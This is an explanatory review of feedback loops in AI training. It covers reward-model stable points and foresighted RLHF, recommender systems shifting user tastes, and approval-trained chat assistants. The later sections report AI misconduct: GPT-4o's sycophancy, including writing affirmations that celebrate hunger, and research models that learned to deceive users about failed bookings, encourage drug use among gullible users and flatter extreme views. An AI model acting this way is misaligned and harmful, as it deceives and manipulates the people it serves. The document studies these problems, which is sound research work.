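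The bracket is a single number, so retraining can change the length of w but not its direction. Every answer the policy gives therefore lies on the line where it started. The judge never scores anything off that line, so the reward model gets no evidence that a better answer lies elsewhere.

Let û be the starting direction and r the distance along it, so that y = rû. The line passes closest to the target at r = C, where C = û·y*, and misses it there by a distance D, where D² = ‖y*‖² − C². The judge's score along the line is therefore

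U(rû) = U_max exp(−τD²) exp(−τ(r − C)²),

and the reward model's prediction is βr². Substituting both into the update gives

r_new = r[1 + (η/β)(U(rû) − βr²)].

The policy moves outward as long as the judge's score is higher than the prediction, and it stops at the distance r* where the two are equal. Under the proposition's assumptions, the judge's score exceeds the prediction all the way to C, so r* lies beyond C, and the steps are small enough for r to reach r* without overshooting. At r* the judge's score is below its maximum on the line, which is itself below U_max unless the line passes through the target.

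A small instance shows what a developer would see. The numbers that follow are a calculation from the proposition, not an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. The target is (2, 2), the starting direction is (1, 0), U_max = 10, τ = 0.2 and β = 0.5, with no weight decay. Then C = 2 and D² = 4, and the best score on the line is 10e^(−0.8) = 4.49. If the policy starts at (1, 0) and η = 0.04, the loop runs like this:

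| Round | Policy's answer | Reward model's prediction | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 0) | 0.50 | 3.68 |
| 1 | (1.25, 0) | 0.79 | 4.02 |
| 2 | (1.58, 0) | 1.25 | 4.34 |
| 3 | (1.97, 0) | 1.94 | 4.49 |
| 4 | (2.37, 0) | 2.81 | 4.37 |
| 5 | (2.67, 0) | 3.56 | 4.11 |
| 6 | (2.79, 0) | 3.88 | 3.97 |
| Limit | (2.81, 0) | 3.94 | 3.94 |

The loop settles near (2.81, 0), where the reward model correctly predicts the judge's score of 3.94. The target, (2, 2), would have scored 10. The penalty for distance doesn't explain the difference, because even with the penalty subtracted, the target scores 8, compared with 1.97 for the policy's answer.

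From round 1 on, the gap between the reward model's prediction and the judge's score shrinks in every round. A developer who tracked only that gap would see steady progress, even though the score peaks in round 3 and then declines.

The reward model never overrates the policy's answer in this run, but it wrongly predicts the effect of changing the answer. At the stable point, it predicts that going one unit further would add 1.40 to the score, whereas the judge's score is falling at a rate of 1.27 per unit. The policy stops there only because the penalty for distance has grown to match the predicted gain.

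This reward model fits the description in Wolf and colleagues' appendix. Refitting it to the judge's verdict on the policy's answer does not change it, and its score for that answer is not inflated. It has zero error on the data it induces, so it is performatively optimal as well as stable, but the policy never gives the better answer.

Other reward models fit the same data just as well. If the weight on the second coordinate were 1 instead of 0, the prediction for (2.81, 0) would still be 3.94, but the policy would move to (2.81, 2), which the judge scores at 8.77. The starting direction matters for the same reason. A loop that began in the direction (1, 1) would settle near (2.79, 2.79), with a prediction and a score of 7.79. The model's prediction matches the judge's score exactly at both stable points, but the score near (2.79, 2.79) is about twice the score at (2.81, 0).

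The example depends on the retraining steps being small. If developers fully refitted the first weight each round, a policy at 2.70 would go to 3.02, then 2.42, 3.58 and 1.52, swinging more widely around the same stable point each time.

### Capacity and old data

A straight line can't represent a peak, and a policy that gives only one answer at a time doesn't explore. A better reward model and a more varied policy might avoid the problem, so Gauthier and colleagues also tested neural reward models with a policy that varied its answers at random. The judge's score again had a single peak, this time in ten dimensions.

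A reward model with two hidden layers of 32 units each led the policy toward the target at first and then away from it. This collapse largely disappeared when the layers had 256 units. The judge was the same in both cases, so the difference came from how well the reward model could represent the judge's preferences.

The researchers also varied how many past answers the small reward model trained on. Raising the number from 1 to 500 did not reliably prevent the collapse, but keeping every answer since the start brought the policy close to the target. This fits with the gain Wolf and colleagues got from pooling. Old answers provide evidence about regions the current policy no longer visits, and without them a reward model can be wrong about those regions without increasing its loss.

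When the judge stays the same, developers can fix a poor stable point by ordinary means. They can use a larger reward model, keep old comparisons, or ask the judge about answers that the policy wouldn't give by itself. Each works because developers can still collect the judge's opinion of those answers.

### A policy that anticipates retraining

Gauthier and colleagues propose a different repair, which changes the policy's training goal. Ordinary RLHF optimises the policy as if the reward model were fixed. Their method, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), also accounts for how the reward model will change when it is retrained on the policy's answers.

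They treat the loop as a Stackelberg game, a game in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader, and the reward model is the follower that refits to whatever the policy produces. A leader that allows for the response should maximise an effective reward:

R(x, y) + ⟨g, I(x, y)⟩.

I(x, y) is the change in the reward model's parameters if the answer y gets slightly more weight in the training data. The vector g is the direction in parameter space that raises the average score of the policy's answers. Their inner product is positive when training the reward model on y would raise later scores. Ordinary RLHF leaves this term out.

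The example with the target at (2, 2) shows why including the term can help. After full retraining, the reward model's score for the policy's answer equals the judge's score. A policy that accounts for this therefore maximises the judge's score minus the penalty. A similar calculation puts its answer near (1.77, 1.77), which the judge scores at 9.80. The policy no longer goes further along the line for the predicted gain, because that gain would vanish at the next retraining.

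Computing the exact term is too expensive for a large model, so Gauthier and colleagues approximate it by asking how training on an answer would change the score of that same answer. Under squared error, the approximation is

−γ(R(x, y) − U(x, y))‖∇R(x, y)‖²,

where γ sets the strength of the correction and ∇R measures how easily a change in the reward model's parameters would move the score. Answers that the reward model overrates lose reward, and answers that it underrates gain some.

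This "relaxed" version requires the judge's true score for every candidate answer, which developers don't normally have. A "lookahead" version instead estimates the reward model's error from its last two versions. If retraining has just raised an answer's score, the reward model was probably underrating it. In a test run, the estimate got the direction of the error right for about 93% of candidates.

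The researchers then tried both versions on a language model with about a billion parameters. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight answers, a selection rule picked one, and both the policy and the reward model trained on it. The resulting models then answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to draw out common falsehoods. A separate language model compared their answers without being told which model wrote each one.

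| Comparison with ordinary iterated RLHF | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Lookahead FPO | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |

The relaxed version has a large lead, but it queried the judge about every candidate before choosing one, while ordinary RLHF used only the reward model's scores. Some of its advantage may come from better information rather than foresight. The lookahead comparison is fairer but gave a weaker result. Almost half the questions ended in a tie, and the lead is only just significant (p = 0.029, one-sided test). All the training used a single random seed.

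The simulated judge is also an odd stand-in for a person. It was a frozen copy of the language model that the policy started from, and it scored each answer by the probability it assigned to the words. The loop never trained the policy for truthfulness, which is what the benchmark measures. Gauthier and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, and they ran the training on a laptop.

### If the judge could change

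In all these experiments, the judge scored any given answer the same in the last round as in the first. Real users' judgments can shift, and none of the experiments tested foresight when they do. The rest of the argument is based on the formulas.

With a fixed judge, an answer's score can rise after accurate retraining only if the reward model had underrated that answer. Anticipating retraining therefore favours answers that the reward model underrates. If the judge can be influenced, the score can also rise because the answer has made the judge like similar answers more. In both cases, the reward model is retrained on the same evidence, a verdict higher than it predicted.

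Suppose a household would rate a stew at 4 and a curry at 3, and its dinner app's reward model has both ratings right. A month of curry would raise the household's rating of curry to 5 and leave its rating of the stew at 4. A policy that maximizes the current scores serves the stew, but one that maximizes the next reward model's scores serves the curry, because 5 is higher than 4, even though the household currently prefers the stew.

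Let U_θ(y) be the verdict on answer y of a judge whom a policy with parameters θ has influenced. If retraining makes the reward model match this judge, a foresighted policy maximises the average of U_θ(y) over its own answers, minus the penalty. It can raise that average by giving answers the judge already likes or by changing θ so that the judge comes to like its answers. These routes correspond to what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Ordinary RLHF rewards only learning, because it holds the reward model fixed while it optimises the policy. This short-sightedness leads to collapse when the judge is fixed, but it would give some protection to a judge who can change.

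That protection is partial, since a short-sighted policy can still change people without any incentive to. Foresight would add the incentive. Gauthier and colleagues observe that the exact correction gives a bonus to answers that push the reward model toward overestimating them. When the judge is fixed, later verdicts can expose an overestimate, but a judge who has come to agree with the answer would confirm it.

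The lookahead version adds a bonus to answers whose scores have just gone up, so it wouldn't need to predict how people respond. If a household had begun to like curry because the app kept serving it, the bonus would lead the app to serve more curry, which could strengthen the taste further. The size of this effect would depend on how fast tastes change, since a correction based on two successive reward models would pick up little of a shift that takes years.

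Foresight could also work against such a shift if the true score in the correction came from judges whom the system had not influenced. Once the household rates the curry at 5, the reward model predicts 5, but an uninfluenced judge with the household's original taste would still give it 3. The relaxed correction would then penalise the curry for being overrated by two points. With γ‖∇R‖² equal to 1, the curry's reward would fall back to 3, and the app would serve the stew. The frozen program in Gauthier and colleagues' experiments is already such a judge. With real people, the developers would have to find out how the household would have rated the curry if the app had not served it so often.

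## A recommender system that narrows its users' tastes

A common worry about recommender systems is that they narrow people's tastes. For example, a household may come to like curry because its app keeps offering it. A model with only two topics is enough to show how this could happen while the system's estimates stay accurate throughout.

### Two topics

Suppose a video site has two topics, A and B, and a user offered one video of each would pick A with probability p. Every month the site estimates p correctly, perhaps with a short quiz, and shows only the topic the user favours. Over the month, the user's taste moves a fifth of the way toward the topic shown, so p becomes p + 0.2(1 − p) after a month of A and 0.8p after a month of B.

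A user who starts at 0.55 goes to 0.64, then 0.712, then 0.770, and keeps rising toward 1. A user who starts at 0.45 goes to 0.36, then 0.288, then 0.230, and keeps falling toward 0. After a year, the first would pick A 97% of the time and the second 3% of the time.

Both ends are stable. When p = 1, the site estimates 1 and shows A, and the user stays at 1. The same is true of B when p = 0. The estimate is right at both ends and was right in every month along the way, so the narrowing came from the rule that turns the estimate into a feed, not from an error about what the user wanted.

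The same estimate leads to a different outcome if the site shows the topics in proportion to p. A user at 0.55 then gets 55% A and 45% B, the two pulls cancel, and the user stays at 0.55. The same happens at every other value of p, so every value is stable.

If the site draws a single topic at random each month, picking A with probability p, then p stays constant only on average. Each user's p jumps from month to month and eventually approaches 0 or 1. A user who starts at 0.55 has a 55% chance of ending up at A and a 45% chance of ending up at B. Across a million such users, the average taste would stay the same year after year while nearly all of them lost interest in one of the topics.

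Retraining returns the same model at 0, at 1 and, with the proportional feed, at every value in between, so stability gives no basis for choosing among these outcomes. Performative risk does differ among them, but it is lowest at 0 and 1, where the user is most predictable.

### Tastes that move toward what people like

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study a similar loop with many topics. They represent a user's taste by a vector p_t of length one and every item by a vector q of length one. The user's rating of an item is the inner product p_t·q, which is the cosine of the angle between the two. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. After the user has watched item q_t, the taste becomes

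p_t + η_t (p_t·q_t) q_t,

rescaled to length one. The step size η_t measures how impressionable the user is. If the user likes the item, the taste moves toward it. If the user dislikes it, the rating is negative and the taste moves away. Researchers on opinion polarization call this biased assimilation.

If the site keeps showing one item, the tangent of the angle between taste and item shrinks by a factor of 1 + η each time. With η = 0.2, a user who starts 60° away from an item initially rates it 0.5. After ten showings, the angle is under 16° and the rating is 0.96. If the user had disliked the item at first, their taste would have converged to the exact opposite of the item.

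The site therefore needs to know very little about the user to get high ratings. Any item less than 90° from the user's taste is enough, and the total shortfall from perfect ratings stays below a fixed bound however long the site runs. To find such an item, the site can show one of two sufficiently different items for a while and switch if the ratings are negative. Unlike the site in the two-topic model, which knew the user's taste before changing it, this site can reach a stable state with excellent ratings after learning little more than which half of the space the taste was in.

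Personalization keeps users from all drifting to the same two poles, because each user converges to an item chosen for them. But users who share a nearest item all converge to it, and the differences between them disappear. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. If a site has fewer items than users, the population's tastes become less varied.

One proposal is to reward the site for keeping p_t close to the user's initial taste p_0. This is a stricter goal than stability, which only requires the taste to stop moving, wherever it ends up. Always showing the item nearest to p_0 doesn't meet this goal, because the taste moves all the way to that item. The harm depends on how close the catalogue's nearest item is to p_0. If it is 10° away, the final taste has a cosine of 0.98 with the original one, but at 40° the cosine falls to 0.77.

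A random mix of items can do better. Suppose one item lies 30° to the left of the user's taste and another 30° to the right, and the site shows each half the time. Their pulls cancel, and the taste stays near where it began. In general, if the site shows item q_i with probability α_i, the expected effect of one showing is to multiply the taste by I + η_tΣ, where

Σ = Σ_i α_i q_i q_iᵀ.

Repeated multiplication turns the taste toward the matrix's leading eigenvector, the direction it stretches most. The site therefore has to choose the probabilities so that this direction is p_0. With the two items at 30° on either side of the user's original direction, the matrix scales that direction by 0.75 and the direction at right angles to it by 0.25. With the items at 50°, the factors are 0.41 and 0.59, so the taste drifts to one side even though the site still shows both items equally often.

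For tastes to stay roughly constant, Dean and Morgenstern need three main conditions:

- The site knows the user's initial taste.
- The catalogue surrounds that taste with items that are close enough to it, and no two of the items in the mix are more than 90° apart.
- The user becomes less impressionable over time, with η_t falling roughly as 1/t. If η_t stays constant, each new video keeps nudging the taste and it never settles, though it may stay close to the target if the nudges are small.

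If these hold, and the step size stays within some technical limits, the total loss of alignment very probably grows only with the logarithm of the number of recommendations, so the average loss per recommendation shrinks toward zero.

The initial taste is hard to determine because every recommendation that reveals it also changes it. Dean and Morgenstern prove that exact ratings identify the initial taste, at least among nearby candidates, if the items shown cover every dimension of taste. They leave the design of an estimator for noisy ratings to future work. Their results are also purely mathematical and depend on people responding according to the formula.

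### Estimating the shift before deployment

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a fix that does not need a formula for how tastes change. It recommends that companies estimate the shift in tastes a recommender would cause before they deploy it, and train it to avoid shifts they have no reason to trust.

Their data are records of past use, consisting of the lists of items that earlier recommenders offered and the item that each user chose from each list. These records don't contain preferences, so the researchers assume a choice model, a formula that connects preferences with choices. If u is the user's preference vector and x an item, the item's value to the user is u·x, and the user chooses it with a probability proportional to

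(share of x in the list) × exp(β u·x).

Here β measures how consistently people choose what they value most.

A neural network takes a user's history and produces a probability distribution over the user's preferences at the next step. The choice model converts this distribution into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices people made. To predict well, the network has to track how preferences change, although it receives only lists and choices.

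Developers can then test a new recommender on simulated users. At each step, the recommender offers a list, the network generates a plausible choice, and both are added to the history for the next step. The average over many runs is a forecast of people's tastes under a recommender that no one has used. Earlier recommenders have already influenced existing users, so a second version of the method first estimates what a user liked at the start from their later choices, then simulates forward from there with a different recommender.

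We can predict how a user's preferences will shift without knowing which shifts are bad. Carroll and colleagues sidestep that question by naming two "safe" reference points. The first is the user's initial preferences, u_0. The second is the natural shift, a form of counterfactual anchor, which they define as the path the user's preferences would take if a recommender picked items at random. They write that this would ideally be the path of a user who knew all the content and could choose freely among it, but no company can collect data on such a user.

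For each reference point, they measure how much more the user values the chosen items than someone with the safe preferences would:

D = Σ_t E[x_t·u_t − x_t·u_t^safe].

They subtract a multiple of each distance from the engagement that the recommender maximises. After rearranging and rescaling, the recommender's reward at each step is

x_t·u_t + ν₁ x_t·u_0 + ν₂ x_t·u_t^rnd,

where u_t^rnd stands for the preferences after a natural shift and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights, both set to one in the experiments. The recommender earns reward for items that the user likes now, would have liked at the start, and would like after natural drift.

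Unlike the penalty in the earlier chilli example, this one also depends on the items the recommender picks, so it can change the behaviour of a short-sighted system as well as one that plans ahead.

### The simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they could not have checked its estimated preferences against real people's true ones. In the simulation, a taste is a direction on a circle, with content spread evenly around it. Users start out near 130°. They choose somewhat more consistently when their taste is near 80° and much more consistently when it is near 270°, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving them to 270°. At each step, users also lean toward preferences that they expect future lists to satisfy, and they expect those lists to resemble the most common items in the current one.

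The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximises engagement at the next step, with a long-horizon one, which uses reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole run. They trained each with and without the penalty. The table gives the total value of the chosen items as measured by three sets of preferences.

| Preferences used to value the items | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Short-sighted with penalty | Long-horizon with penalty |
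|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's current ones | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| The initial ones | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Those after a natural shift | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system gets the most engagement by driving users from their initial tastes into one region of the circle. They end up enjoying items that they would have been indifferent to at first and would have disliked if their tastes had shifted naturally. The short-sighted system moves users in the same way but less far, although it has no incentive to steer them.

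With the penalty, the long-horizon system has the highest sum, as expected, since it was trained to maximize that sum. The penalty lowers its engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a 30% loss. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would agree. Compared with the ordinary short-sighted system, the loss is only about 8%. The items also fit the users' initial preferences better than their current ones (6.21 against 5.28), so the users' tastes still changed even though the recommender kept serving what they had liked at the start.

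The researchers obtained these results with the true formula for the users' behaviour. When they trained the penalised long-horizon system on the network's simulated users instead, it did nearly as well, with a true sum of 15.52. The network was less reliable at detecting harm. It estimated a sum of 7.17 for an unpenalised system whose true sum was 3.36. For the unpenalised system in the table, it estimated a value of 2.05 under natural preferences, when the true value was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised systems above the unpenalised ones, so a company could use such estimates to choose between two recommenders, but not to conclude that either is safe.

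The test also favoured the method in one respect, because in half of the training records the recommender showed an even spread of content 80% of the time, which is close to the random recommender whose effects the network had to predict. A company that has only ever personalised its feeds would have to extrapolate much further. The choice model is another weakness, because different preferences can produce the same choices, and they can be distinguished only by assuming a formula. The network still performed fairly well in a test with a wrong formula, and its errors in predicting choices, which a company can observe, were a good indicator of how wrong the formula was.

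### Which drift counts as natural?

Both reference points have problems. Using initial preferences treats every change as suspect, including changes people would have gone through anyway. Carroll and colleagues call this proposal very crude and say they don't want a system that tries to keep people's preferences static. They therefore add the natural shift, but a random recommender also influences people.

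A random feed's influence depends on what is in the catalogue. In the two-topic model, a random feed with equal amounts of A and B moves a user from 0.55 to 0.54, then to 0.532, and on toward 0.5. If 90% of the site's videos are about A, a random feed moves a user from 0.45 to 0.54 in the first month and eventually to 0.9. The "natural" version of this user prefers A only because producers make more of it.

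Recommending at random isn't neutral, even when the catalogue is balanced. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, where content is evenly spread, users' tastes under the random recommender drift mostly toward a region around 80°, because simulated users get more out of their choices there. They point out that 270° isn't necessarily a desirable place to end up just because engagement is higher there. By the same reasoning, nothing in the model makes 80° desirable either.

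Dean and Morgenstern report a stronger result by Jan Hązła and colleagues for their own type of update rule. If everyone watches the same items, drawn uniformly at random, and stays equally impressionable, the population almost surely splits into two opposite camps in the long run. It is unclear whether this also happens when people become less impressionable. But in this model, a company that trains its recommender with a penalty for departing from the random baseline could be treating polarization as natural.

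The penalty also fails to prevent narrowing in one case of the two-topic model, according to a calculation from the formula rather than a published experiment. If the random feed contains equal amounts of both topics, then for the user who starts at 0.55, A is worth more than B at the start under current, initial and natural preferences. Showing A widens the gap in current preferences, and the other two continue to favour A. A recommender that maximises the sum of the three will show only A, and the user will go to 1, just as without the penalty.

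The penalty restrains a system that would shift people toward things they would not have liked before. It does much less to restrain one that gives people more and more of what they already slightly preferred, which is what narrowing usually means. A heavier penalty could change this, but only if it were heavy enough to make the user's current enjoyment count against the recommender. To prevent narrowing, a company would do better to control the mix of items directly, as Dean and Morgenstern do.

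Companies could at least test whether random changes to a feed alter people's tastes. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. Each group saw more of one category, such as television series, in place of randomly selected titles from outside it. The changes were about as large as those in Netflix's routine tests of its algorithm. The experiment measured how users' choices responded while the extra titles were shown. If Netflix also asked the same users to rate a fixed set of titles before the experiment and some months after it, the company could find out whether the extra exposure had changed their tastes.

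### What platforms have measured

Most recent field studies measure what people watch, which can change without any change in taste. Their results don't look much like the two-topic model. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users in which a better recommender shifted viewing from a few superstar titles to a larger number of moderately popular ones. People also watched more and relied more on recommendations. But a population's viewing can spread over more titles while each person's viewing narrows. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, roughly this would happen on a site with a large catalogue, because each user moves toward a different item.

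*Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) follows individual TikTok users, which is closer to the question. Over time, TikTok recommended less popular videos to them, and they spent more time on the app. Within a session, they often stayed in a narrow "micro-bubble" of similar videos, but the topic of the bubble changed, and over longer periods they saw a much broader range. This is some evidence that viewing doesn't steadily narrow to a single topic, but it is not conclusive, because the data are records of what people watched on TikTok, with no comparison group that used a different recommender.

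Researchers can also easily mistake a change in the recommender for a change in its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analysed a randomized experiment from 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Between 1 and 5 a.m. each night for a week, the platform boosted the ranking of short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. Each user in the treatment group received at most one boosted video, while the average user received about 400 videos a day. During that week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group than in the control group. Eight weeks later, it was still 3.6% higher.

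The recommendations had changed as well. Over those eight weeks, the share of gaming videos was 3.9% higher than in the control group, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. Luo and colleagues think the campaign changed the platform's estimates of users' tastes rather than the tastes themselves, although these figures alone could also suggest a change in taste. On their account, the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content and so rarely showed it to them. The few responses to that content were too weak to trigger an update, so the wrong estimate stayed in place until the campaign produced new evidence.

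If they are right, a real system had settled on a mistaken view of its users for lack of evidence, like the reward model in the last section. But their evidence is indirect. They argue that the effect of mere persuasion would have faded once the campaign ended, but a lasting change in taste would also have persisted, and the feed would have followed it. The share of celebrity entertainment, the category closest to the campaign, rose by only 0.6% over the eight weeks, much less than that of games, which fits awkwardly with their explanation. They found that the largest gains tended to be in categories also watched by users who strongly liked celebrity content, and they ran further tests to rule out that the videos had acted as advertising.

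The clearest evidence that a feed can change the people who judge it comes from political research that asked users for their views directly. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used the platform more and moved toward more conservative positions. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to believe that the investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable.

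In the study of nearly 5,000 people, switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, says this is because people kept following accounts that the algorithm had introduced them to, so the chronological feed still showed them posts from those accounts.

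Turning a recommender off for some users may not measure the natural shift, or what they would have preferred without it. On X, this would have measured people whom the algorithm had already influenced, reading a feed that it had helped to assemble. Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms found no political effects when researchers switched the algorithm off, but the X results suggest that the algorithm could still have had effects before then. A better comparison would be with people who have not yet used the recommender or, failing that, with an estimate of users' initial preferences like the one that Carroll and colleagues attempt.

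The X experiment supports the simulations' assumption that a feed can change people's judgments and not only their clicks. It doesn't support the assumption that those judgments keep moving in the same direction until they reach an extreme, since it lasted seven weeks and measured a shift in opinion rather than a loss of variety. The University of St.Gallen reports strong effects on opinions about current issues but none on which party people identified with, and suggests that deeper identities may take much longer to shift. The simulations give each user a single set of preferences that all respond to the feed in the same way, so they can't represent someone whose opinions change within weeks while their party identification stays the same.

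## Chat assistants trained on the approval of people they influence

A chat assistant can influence a person and collect that person's rating in the same conversation. For example, someone describes a quarrel with a sister, reads the reply, and presses thumbs up or thumbs down. If the reply has changed how that person sees the quarrel, the assistant has influenced the person rating it. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on such ratings, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

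### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the reward in the company's reinforcement learning combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The April update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another signal.

Besides the thumbs ratings, the update included changes involving memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably added to the shift toward flattery.

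Changing the reward weights can have this effect even if nobody's ratings change. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. The candid answer gets the higher reward, 0.72 to 0.66, if thumbs ratings make up 40% of the total, but the flattering answer does, 0.74 to 0.68, if they make up 60%.

The new model praised users, but it also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article about the episode, cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

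Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases tracked flattery. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small number of users and measured things such as their thumbs ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how they used ChatGPT. These users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of approval as the training, so it was poorly suited to catching a fault in that approval.

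The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

The loop never settled, because OpenAI's staff stopped it from outside after one update, and the company reported no retraining on ratings of the flattering version. The episode is good evidence that approval can push a model toward flattery, but it isn't an example of a stable point. It also doesn't show that ChatGPT had changed anyone's standards, since people may have had a weakness for praise all along, and people whose standards never change can still reward the wrong answers.

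OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help if people come to regret the assistant's praise. But if months of praise change what satisfies people, they will judge the assistant by standards that its praise has changed.

### Flattery and people's view of their own conduct

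In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether flattery changes how people judge themselves. They first measured how common flattery was in 11 language models from 2025 and earlier. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

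One person asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The Decoder reports that the top-voted human reply was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up commendable and the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, the researchers randomly assigned 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical version of GPT-4o for eight rounds.

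After the live chats, people in the flattering group rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than people in the critical group. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise, make amends, or change their behaviour. The effects were larger for the imagined quarrels, at 2.04 and 1.53 points for feeling in the right and 1.45 and 1.03 points for willingness to make repairs. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, half of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read a critical one.

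People nevertheless preferred the flattering version. In the live chats, they rated the quality of its answers about 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that an AI had written the reply and others that a person had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but it influenced their judgment just as much.

The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the experiments had no neutral version. In the live chats, one version had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). The 1.04-point gap could therefore come from flattery raising people's conviction, criticism lowering it, or both. The researchers explain that a neutral version is difficult to design because people often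 read neutral replies as approval.

The experiments also measured two different judgments. The groups differed in how people judged their own conduct, but a company trains its assistant on how people judge its answers. Each participant rated the answers only once, after the assistant had already influenced them. The higher ratings could therefore reflect either a liking for praise that people already had or a new certainty that the assistant had given them.

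### When the same reply persuades and pleases

If people rate flattering replies higher, training on those ratings will favour flattery even if it doesn't affect anyone's judgment. The result could be harder to undo if the flattery also affects people's judgment.

Suppose users of a candid assistant would give a thumbs up to 62% of candid replies and 60% of flattering ones. A month with a flattering assistant makes users more certain that they are in the right, and they would then give a thumbs up to only 57% of candid replies but 63% of flattering ones. If a company starts with the candid assistant and tries out a few flattering replies, it finds that candid replies get more approval and keeps the assistant as it is. If it starts with the flattering assistant, it finds the opposite and keeps that one.

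Both assistants are therefore stable. A company that compared their approval rates would choose the flattering one, which gets 63% to the other's 62%. A company that already used the flattering assistant could also run a fair test of candid replies on its users and conclude that people don't want such replies.

The example assumes that people who are surer of themselves rate candid replies lower, which Cheng and colleagues didn't test. Their results also suggest that the candid assistant may not be stable, since people preferred flattery after a single conversation. In that case retraining would lead to flattery whether the assistant started out candid or flattering, and the change in users' judgment would only strengthen their preference for it.

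### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already shown how far a model might go to get a thumbs up. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had language models play the users. They repeatedly collected conversations with simulated ratings and trained the assistant on them, until the reward stopped rising. They trained it with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which works with single thumbs ratings and doesn't need comparisons between answers.

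Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four of their settings:

- When users of a therapy chatbot wanted to take drugs or commit violence, it learned to encourage them.
- When a booking failed, a travel assistant learned to claim that it had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, an advice assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks.
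- When users asked about politics, the assistant learned to agree strongly with their views, however extreme.

Most therapy clients presumably wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so the researchers ran a version in which only a small share of users did. They gave those users background stories suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their drug use, while it behaved properly with almost everyone else.

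A company that watched its average ratings could easily miss this. If the model raised approval among that 2% from 20% to 90%, overall approval would rise by only 1.4 percentage points. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing safety examples into the training and having another model filter out problematic conversations helped in some settings, but led to subtler manipulation in others.

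The simulated users followed fixed rules for giving feedback, so the experiments show a model exploiting its judges, not changing their standards. The booking assistant could get a thumbs up without changing anyone's standards because users couldn't see that the booking had failed, and a real traveller would take back that approval after discovering the failure at the airport.

Ratings from real users are less one-sided. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines thumbs ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments, or actions received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. When the distortion seemed to have actually happened, approval was still above average if users had taken on a distorted picture of reality, but well below average if their value judgments or actions had been distorted.

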